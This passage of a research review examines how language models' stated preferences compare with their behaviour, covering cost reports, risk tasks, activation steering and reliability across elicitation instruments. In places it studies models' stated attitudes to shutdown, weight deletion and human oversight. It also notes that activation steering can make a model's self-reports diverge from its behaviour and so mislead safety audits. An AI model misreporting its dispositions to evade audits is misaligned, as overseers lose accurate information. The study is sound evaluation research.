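In an invented example, a model reports losses of 10 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring, and puts the chance of disease at 20%. The expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for answering "ill" and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for answering "not ill", so deferring has the lowest, at 0.5. If the model answers "not ill", its decision contradicts its reported losses. A loss of 2 for a missed case would explain the decision, because the expected loss of "not ill" would then be only 0.4.

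Yamin and colleagues computed how often the models' actual decisions matched those implied by each set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

All the models overstated how much more weight their decisions gave to a missed case than to a false alarm. Asking them to report costs for a specific patient did not reliably help. It raised Llama's figure to 60.4%, almost level with the figure for the inferred costs, but lowered DeepSeek's to 32.4%.

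The comparison favours the inferred costs because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the models' decisions. Three costs are too few to fit much noise, but they could still reflect a simple habit. Some models deferred nearly every time, and a very low cost of deferring would match almost all of those decisions without showing much about how those models weigh errors.

The inferred costs also changed with the prompt. Models deferred less when the prompt included their own earlier estimates of the probability of disease, so the inferred cost of deferring rose, even though those estimates added no new information about the patient. A model asked to report "its" costs might therefore be unable to give one right answer.

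Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to name only the attribute that mattered most. The models chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes such as safety and durability. A logistic regression fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. Freedman and Toni also used it to identify the "driver" of each choice, the attribute that most supported the predicted option. The models named the driver 61.0% of the time.

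That 61.0% match rate is hard to interpret. The regression predicted the wrong option in about a fifth of cases. Its driver then supported an option the model had rejected, so a match was unlikely. If every match came from the correctly predicted cases, the models named the driver in about 76% of those. But a guess among the attributes favouring the chosen option would also often be right in those cases, because usually only one or two of the four do. Mismatches were also more common in close decisions. When one attribute clearly dominated, the model's answer and the driver disagreed only 11% of the time.

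Freedman and Toni's intervention is more convincing. They took 314 cases where the attribute that drove the model's choice, according to a regression, differed from the one the model named. They then removed each of the two in turn and asked again. Removing the driver changed the choice 59% of the time, and removing the named attribute changed it 36% of the time. In these cases, the regression was a better guide to what would change the model's choice than the model's own explanation. However, the models named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, in at most 0.3% of cases, so their explanations were not arbitrary.

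### Self-reported risk and the Columbia Card Task

The Columbia Card Task is a standard behavioural measure of risk-taking. The player turns over cards one at a time, collecting points for each gain card, and can stop at any time. A loss card ends the round and deducts points, so turning over more cards means taking more risk.

Kocielnik and colleagues asked their 11 models about their intentions in this game, using statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully". The correlation between stated intention and play was 0.22 when the models did both in the same conversation and 0.12 when they did them in separate ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Big Five, a questionnaire about broad personality traits such as neuroticism, did not predict play.

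Stated intention and play correlated at only 0.12, partly because neither measure was very consistent. Between the two kinds of session, a model's stated intentions correlated at 0.23 and its play at 0.41. If these figures are treated as reliabilities, the correlation between intention and play could be at most about 0.31 (the square root of 0.23 × 0.41). The observed 0.12 is still low against that maximum, but less so than against a maximum of 1.

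Frey and colleagues reported in 2017 that people's answers to questionnaires about risk are also only weakly related to how they behave in risk-taking tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues cite human correlations of about 0.25 to 0.50 between intentions and the specific behaviour intended, and of rarely more than 0.20 between broad traits and behaviour. A low correlation on the card task is therefore not evidence that language models are unusually inconsistent. The human and model correlations aren't strictly comparable, though, because human studies compare different people, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues compare each model with itself across temperatures, random seeds, system prompts and two versions of the questions.

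The link is even weaker in comparisons between models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, suspected that human personality tests cover the wrong things, and wrote 300 questions about typical habits of language models, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five stable traits. People then rated the same traits in the models' replies to ordinary requests. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at an average of 0.09, whereas ratings by language-model judges correlated with the human ratings at 0.51. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

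Asking about more relevant habits therefore did not close the gap, but the wording may still have been the problem. Contreras also wrote short scenarios about the same habits, and the models' answers to those were unrelated to their answers to the direct statements (a correlation of −0.07). If two ways of asking about the same habit rank the models differently, we should expect at least one of them to fail to predict behaviour.

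### Steering what a model reports and what it does

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, looked inside four small open-weight models for the cause of the gap between self-report and behaviour. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activations while it answers. To build most of the directions, they recorded the activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as descriptions of a thrill-seeker and of a cautious person, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added the same direction at the same strength while the model answered a questionnaire and, separately, while it played the card task or a game about inflating a balloon without bursting it. If a single internal attitude controlled both the questionnaire answers and the behaviour in the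 games, the same direction should change both.

The table gives the number of tests in which a direction clearly beat random directions.

| Source of the direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a personality or a risk-taker | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

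Only the instructions seemed to affect both self-reports and behaviour. Much of their effect on behaviour came from surface features, such as the idea of a large quantity in "flip as many cards as possible". After the experimenters removed these features from the steering vectors, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-reports, so adding one and subtracting the other made models report more risk-taking while playing more cautiously, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of attempts.

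A developer or attacker with access to a model's activations could evidently make its self-reports misleading, which is a good reason not to rely on questionnaires alone in a safety audit. The experiment is less conclusive about why unaltered models show a gap between self-reports and behaviour. Directions built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. A direction learned from turning over cards may represent "turn over more cards" and have little to do with risk in general. If it barely changes how much a model inflates balloons, its failure to change questionnaire answers isn't evidence of a special divide between words and actions.

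Zhu and colleagues' results with Gemma 2 9B support this reading, since their directions for prices and choices became similar when both tasks concerned the same family of gambles. Repeating the steering experiment with a questionnaire about the exact decisions in the card task would test whether closer matching makes the two sets of directions more similar.

### Four explanations of a gap

When a model's stated preference doesn't match its behaviour, the self-report may be inaccurate, or the researcher may have compared two different questions. The model may also have preferences that depend on the setting, or no preference at all. These explanations predict different results when a researcher measures the same decision, such as how many cards to turn over at stated odds, several times in fresh sessions.

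| Explanation | The same decision in a new but equivalent form | The same decision in a different setting | The model's forecast of that exact decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor self-knowledge | Same choice | Same choice | Wrong |
| Mismatched questions | Same choice | Same choice | Right |
| Context-dependent preferences | Same choice | A different choice, repeatably | Right only if the forecast specifies the setting |
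| No underlying preference | Changes with irrelevant details | Changes with irrelevant details | No better than a guess based on the wording |

A new form of the task might rename the cards or swap the order of the options, while a different setting might turn the game into an investment for a client. The forecast has to be about the actual decision at the actual odds, because asking "Are you cautious?" would bring back the mismatch between a general question and a specific choice.

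The existing evidence does not favour a single explanation for all the results. Freedman and Toni's interventions support poor self-knowledge as an explanation, because the models' choices followed a pattern that their own accounts missed. Mismatched questions account for much of Gu and colleagues' result, and probably explain why broad personality tests failed to predict behaviour on the card task. The changing costs in Yamin and colleagues' study look like context-dependence, as does the sycophancy that depended on whether a questionnaire came first. The poor transfer between the card and balloon games is what we would expect if the models had no general attitude to risk, although they could still have a stable attitude within each game.

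Zhou and Ackerman's result fits none of the four neatly. Their models may rank outcomes consistently and report the ranking correctly, but lack any mechanism by which the ranking affects their effort. Alternatively, training may have taught them to do equally good work for everyone. Slama and colleagues propose testing the second possibility by comparing models with different amounts of helpfulness training. If preferences affect the quality of work only in the models with less of this training, the training was suppressing that effect.

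Poor self-knowledge is easiest to test when the researcher already knows the preference. Buchanan and Foster trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios at two known levels of risk aversion. A researcher could ask such copies which of two new portfolios they would pick, using fresh sessions that show none of their choices. If they choose as trained but forecast wrongly, they lack self-knowledge. Kocielnik and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which models trained on risky choices began to describe themselves as risk-seeking, which gives some reason to expect correct forecasts. The forecasts should be about specific portfolios because a model could learn to call itself bold without knowing how much risk it would accept.

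## Whether different instruments agree

Two ways of asking the same model about the same outcomes can give conflicting results, as self-reports and behaviour can. Published findings don't show how often this happens, because the studies differ in too many respects. For example, Mazeika and colleagues reported coherent preferences, while Mikaelson and colleagues found them in only about a tenth of their combinations of model and game. The two studies used different models, outcomes and instruments, and any of these could explain the contrast.

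Hung tested how much the instrument matters by holding the models and outcomes fixed and changing only the way of asking. The study used 15 outcomes related to AI welfare, eight models and five instruments, and repeated every combination five times. One instrument was a forced choice between two outcomes, and another asked the model to predict which outcome it would choose. Two were points games, one describing the intensity of an outcome in numbers and the other in words. The last asked directly for an exchange rate between outcomes.

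### Dividing up the variation

Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in a set of scores among the factors the researcher varied. Suppose model X scores one point higher than model Y on acceptance of shutdown when tested with forced choices. If X also scores one point higher in the points game, the difference seems to come from the models. If X scores one point lower in the points game, the average difference is zero, and each result applies only to the models as tested with that instrument.

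The five instruments use different units, so Hung standardised the scores separately for each model and instrument. This removes overall differences between models, such as one model being more averse to everything on the list, and leaves only how each model orders the outcomes. The table gives the variance from each source for the five models with complete data.

| Source | What it means | Variance |
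|---|---|---|
| Outcome | All models and instruments favour some outcomes over others | 0.1883 |
| Instrument by outcome | An instrument raises or lowers an outcome for every model | 0.3124 |
| Model by outcome | A model favours an outcome more than other models do, whatever the instrument | 0.0279 |
| Model by instrument by outcome | A model favours an outcome more than other models do, but only with a particular instrument | 0.1963 |
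| Residual | Scores change between repeats | 0.3279 |

Hung's main result compares the two rows that distinguish one model from another:

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

So 87.6% of the differences between models' orderings changed with the instrument. Imprecise scores would produce some of this even if the instruments measured the same thing. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies in which each model answered all five instruments from a single set of preferences. The share that changed with the instrument averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%, so imprecision alone is unlikely to explain the result.

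The 87.6% concerns only differences between models. Whether one model's ordering would hold under a different instrument also depends on the ordering that all the models share. With enough repeats to remove the noise, the variances imply that a model's orderings under two of these instruments would correlate at about 0.30 on average (0.2162 / 0.7249). That is low, though higher than the 12.4% left over from Hung's ratio might suggest.

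### More instruments or more repeats

The same variances show how well a larger study would do. With I instruments and R repeats, the reliability of the differences between the models' orderings is:

reliability = 0.0279 / [ 0.0279 + 0.1963/I + 0.3279/(I × R) ]

With five instruments and five repeats, the denominator is 0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131, and the reliability is 0.348. With one instrument and one repeat, the reliability is 0.0279 / 0.5521, or 0.051.

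Extra repeats shrink only the last term, while extra instruments shrink the last two. The difference is large even when the total amount of data stays the same:

| Instruments | Repeats of each | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.57 |

The reliability of a single instrument could not exceed 0.124, however many times it was repeated. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar result by Žatuchin, in which increasing the repeats from one to 20 raised the coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

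Hung applies the reliability of 0.051 to published studies that use one instrument. This understates their reliability, because those studies repeat their questions many times. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, asked about each pair 20 times. If Hung's variances applied to their outcomes, the reliability would be closer to 0.12, which is still poor.

Hung also calculates that reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each. This assumes the new instruments would differ as much as the first five do, so adding another slightly reworded forced choice would help much less.

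All these figures are imprecise because they rest on five models. Under the usual assumptions of independent and normally distributed effects, Hung's variances imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.58 for the reliability estimate of 0.348. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar analysis of safety scores, using five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (software that organises how a model works through a task). The coefficient was 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Hung's data are good evidence that the reliability is below 0.80, but they do not show precisely how far below.

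### Agreement within families of instruments

Hung also averaged the scores across all eight models and checked whether the instruments put the 15 outcomes in the same order.

| Instruments compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Forced choice and predicting one's own choice | 0.99 |
| Points game with numbers and points game with words | 0.86 |
| Forced choice and points game with numbers | 0.01 |
| Forced choice and points game with words | −0.29 |

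Instruments of the same kind agreed closely, but forced choices and points games showed almost no correlation. The correlation of 0.99 between predicted and forced choices is weak evidence of a stable preference, because the two questions are almost the same. The low correlations between forced choices and points games are also uncertain. With 15 outcomes, a measured correlation of 0.01 has a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 0.5, so the data do not rule out moderate agreement.

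The negative correlations may be an error. Hung scored every instrument so that a higher number meant greater willingness to accept the outcome, and expected all ten correlations to be positive. Two were negative, and both involved the points game with words. Hung had to write new wording for the favourable end of that game's scale, and acknowledges that a reversed scale would produce the same two results.

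Agreement can be good when a study uses only one format. In Didenko and colleagues' study of cultural values, changing the role, topic, language or temperature could move scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept roughly the same rank order. Someone comparing models could rely on such a ranking for questions of this type, but a points game or free-text answers might rank them differently.

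### The exception of human oversight

When Hung analysed each outcome separately, reliability ranged from zero to 0.894. The highest figure was for human oversight, where the variance between models was 0.154, the part that changed with the instrument was 0.047, and the residual was 0.223:

0.154 / (0.154 + 0.047/5 + 0.223/25) = 0.894

The instruments therefore largely agreed about which models were more willing than others to accept oversight, though this doesn't show that all the models favour it. The interval is again wide, at roughly 0.60 to 0.99, but the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, even though it is the best of 15 results. The next highest results were for criticism (0.769) and the properties of a successor model (0.746).

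Four outcomes had an estimated reliability of zero: deletion of the model's weights, reduced computing capacity, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory between conversations. This does not mean the models were indifferent. They gave clearly different answers about weight deletion, but which model seemed most averse to it depended on the instrument. The part of the variance that changed with the instrument was 0.683 for weight deletion, the largest for any outcome.

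### Do Hung's instruments ask the same question?

A forced choice measures which of two outcomes a model prefers. In a points game, the model has to give up a point to avoid an outcome, so the result also depends on how strictly it follows the instruction to collect points and whether it believes the threat. If models differ in either respect, that difference contributes to the 87.6% even if their preferences are the same.

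The intensity scales cause a different problem, because the same level may not be equally severe for different outcomes. Suppose a model tolerates criticism up to level 5 and shutdown up to level 3. Criticism looks more acceptable, but level 3 of shutdown may be far worse than level 5 of criticism. This mismatch could explain why points games and forced choices order the outcomes differently. It would not explain the 87.6%, because it affects every model in the same way and so adds to the instrument-by-outcome row.

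Hung used one wording for each instrument and wrote the exchange-rate and prediction questions for the study, so some of the disagreement may come from the wording rather than the type of instrument. Running several paraphrases of each instrument would separate these two effects.

Missing data also limit the result, since Hung dropped three models, including Claude, the model covered by Anthropic's promise about retirement interviews. Hung kept Gemini although nearly all its exchange rates were zero, and standardising scores that hardly vary magnifies the few exceptions. But the main result does not depend on Gemini or the exchange-rate question, because the instrument share stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung removed any one model or instrument.

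### Separating a trait from a response bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested a specific way in which an instrument can create a profile. They gave questionnaires and choice tasks designed for people to 56 models and asked whether differences between the models came from traits or from a tendency to favour one end of the answer scale. Their equation for one answer is:

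answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, and b is the response bias. The sign k is +1 for a forward item, where a high answer indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse item, where a high answer indicates less.

Suppose a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5 contains the forward item "I enjoy taking risks" and the reverse item "I prefer to play it safe". A respondent who answers 4 and 2 has a trait score of 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4 and an agreement bias of (4 + 2)/2 − 3 = 0. Another who answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3 and an agreement bias of (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1. The forward item alone would give both respondents a 4, so it can't distinguish a liking for risk from a tendency to agree.

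The calculation resembles the correction for option order, but it also detects a respondent's tendency to agree with every statement. Swapping the options would miss this tendency, because such a respondent chooses "agree" wherever it appears.

Across many respondents, a trait pushes the averages of the forward and reverse items in opposite directions, while a bias pushes them in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between the two averages, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is:

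bias share = (1 + ρ) / 2

On a 300-item personality inventory, the correlation for neuroticism was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, which gives bias shares of 9% and 84%. Across all five personality traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models.

Five models gave the same number to every item, but excluding them would lower the range only from 81–90% to about 78–87%. The correlations hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues dropped reverse items that contained a negation, so trouble with negation is not the cause either. But the share depends on how much the models' traits differ. If developers had trained all 56 models to have nearly the same personality, even a modest bias would explain most of the remaining differences. The 81–90% range therefore means that the inventory is poor at telling models apart,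 not that bias makes up that share of any one model's answer.

### The risk instruments

Meyer and colleagues also used 24 risk instruments that Frey and colleagues had given to 1,507 people. Twenty-one of the instruments are self-report scales on subjects such as thrill-seeking and impulsiveness, and the other three are tasks in which the respondent chooses between gambles or works through a price list. The 81–90% figure does not cover these instruments, and the evidence about them is of a different kind.

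Only nine of the 24 instruments contain both forward and reverse items. In a gamble task, an item is forward if B is the riskier option and reverse if A is. On an index where zero means no bias, the models averaged 0.51 on these nine and 0.30 on the personality inventory. Across both domains, the average was 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones. The figure for people was 0.09, but that overstates the gap between models and people because it comes from pooled answers, in which individuals' biases partly cancel.

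The other evidence is that, across all 29 instruments, including the five personality scales, the items agreed with each other less as the proportion of reverse items rose. The correlation was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. When an instrument had few or no reverse items, the models' Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. When forward and reverse items were balanced, alpha was negative, as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. Alpha becomes negative when a model keeps choosing the same end of the scale, because it then appears to seek risk on half of the items and avoid it on the rest.

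The safer option has the same letter in every item of Holt and Laury's price list, so a model's preference for one letter could make the list look like a reliable measure of risk attitude.

One of the nine comparisons, the task with described gambles, is ambiguous because its forward and reverse items also differed in whether the gambles involved gains or losses. If the safe gain and the risky loss have the same label, a chooser who is cautious about gains and bold about losses, as in prospect theory, will pick that label every time. The equation will then count a real risk attitude as response bias. To remove the ambiguity, a researcher would need gains and losses under both labels.

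Meyer and colleagues ran the risk instruments on the proprietary models without reasoning, so the size of the bias may differ in models that reason before choosing. They also used temperature zero in the main runs, which can turn a slight preference for a label into a constant answer. The temperature setting cannot explain the overall pattern, which persisted when they read the answer probabilities of open-weight models directly.

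Human risk measures also disagree. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* notes that attitude questionnaires and tasks that record risky behaviour cover different aspects of risk. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* nevertheless reports that one general factor accounted for 61% of the explained variance across 39 human measures. Among 109 people who repeated the measures after six months, that factor had a reliability of 0.85, although many individual tasks were much less reliable. Nobody can tell whether language models have such a factor until the response bias is removed from their scores, because a bias common to many instruments would look like a general factor.

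### Ratings, choices and free text

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats on the same 5,144 situations, most of them moral or practical dilemmas. The study tested 35 configurations of open-weight models, 20 trained to follow instructions and 15 not. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own answer. It also completed a 40-item questionnaire about values, which did not use these situations.

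Seventeen configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices to compare. In all of them, the ratings predicted the choices better than chance, and ten also passed every check the researchers had set in advance. Among those ten, the median model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time. This probably understates the agreement, because ties in the ratings counted as half a success and the rating scale had only six levels. If 30% of the pairs had been tied, the median model would have chosen the higher-rated response in about 83% of the remaining pairs.

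Chetvergov and colleagues then used another language model to infer how strongly the ratings, choices and written answers expressed ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. For each configuration, they checked whether the values ranked in the same order under two formats.

| Formats compared | Median rank correlation | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 | 17 |
| Choices and free text | 0.50 | 23 |
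| Ratings and free text | 0.43 | 18 |
| Questionnaire and free text | 0.04 | 14 |

In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When it had to choose between responses, it chose a different one in all eight comparisons that included it. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended a divorce lawyer and a plan for regaining control, so an average of the three results would not describe any of them.

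The 0.73 correlation between ratings and choices is partly built into the method, because both formats use the same ready-made responses and a preference for longer or more conventional ones would affect both in the same way. The lower correlations with free text are also questionable, because the scoring model found no values in nearly half of the written answers. For this reason, Chetvergov and colleagues treat all the correlations between value profiles as provisional. The wording also changed with the format. The rating prompt asked how similar a response was to the model's "own thoughts", the choice prompt asked what the model would do or endorse, and the free-text prompt asked what should be done.

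*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) suggests that free text is an unreliable measure of values. In five small models, values inferred from short answers correlated weakly with those inferred from long ones, but values inferred from two kinds of long answer also correlated weakly with each other. A weak correlation between choices and free text may therefore be due more to the difficulty of scoring free text than to a conflict between the two.

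Chetvergov and colleagues found the strongest link between formats when they later had each model choose between its own written answer and the ready-made responses. Their score was the share of comparisons in which the model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus the share in which it chose the ready-made response in both. The median was 0.79, and all 17 configurations that met the reporting criteria favoured their own answers. The models may have been standing by their judgements, but they may also have preferred answers that were more detailed, having been written for the situation, or more familiar in style. Offering each model another model's written answer would help to separate these explanations.

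### What agreement would prove

Agreement between instruments makes an artefact less likely only if the instruments have different weaknesses. For the gamble in the first section, option order can bias a forced choice, arithmetic errors and rounding can distort a stated certainty equivalent, and bad planning can distort the choices of an agent given a budget. If all three instruments implied a certainty equivalent of about $25, none of these errors could explain the result on its own. Three differently worded forced choices would be much weaker evidence, because option order could bias all of them.

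Agreement between two instruments supports only claims about what they agree on. If they agree only about which tasks a model prefers to doing nothing, that can support the claim that it prefers writing a poem to doing nothing, but not that it prefers writing a poem twice as strongly as some other task.

Even perfect agreement between instruments would not show that the answers express a preference, because a model's ranking of cities by population could be just as consistent. It also would not show that the ranking affects how hard the model works, as Zhou and Ackerman's results illustrate.

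Disagreement between instruments is as easy to overinterpret as agreement. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* explains that researchers can test whether preferences are stable only if they assume that the method of asking makes no difference, and can test the method only if they assume that preferences are stable. If a points game and a forced choice give conflicting results, the model may lack a stable preference, or one of the instruments may be measuring something else.

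Researchers can partly avoid this problem by giving the model a known preference. The prompt could describe a client with no other wealth whose utility is the square root of money, and the researcher could then use each instrument to elicit that client's preferences. The correct certainty equivalent for the gamble is $25, so the client should take a sure $40 over the gamble. If the model's forced choices fit these answers but its stated valuations are $50, either the valuation question is flawed or the model cannot do the calculation it requires. An instrument that fails this test cannot support claims about the model's own risk attitude, and passing is evidence only that the instrument works when the model knows what it is supposed to prefer.
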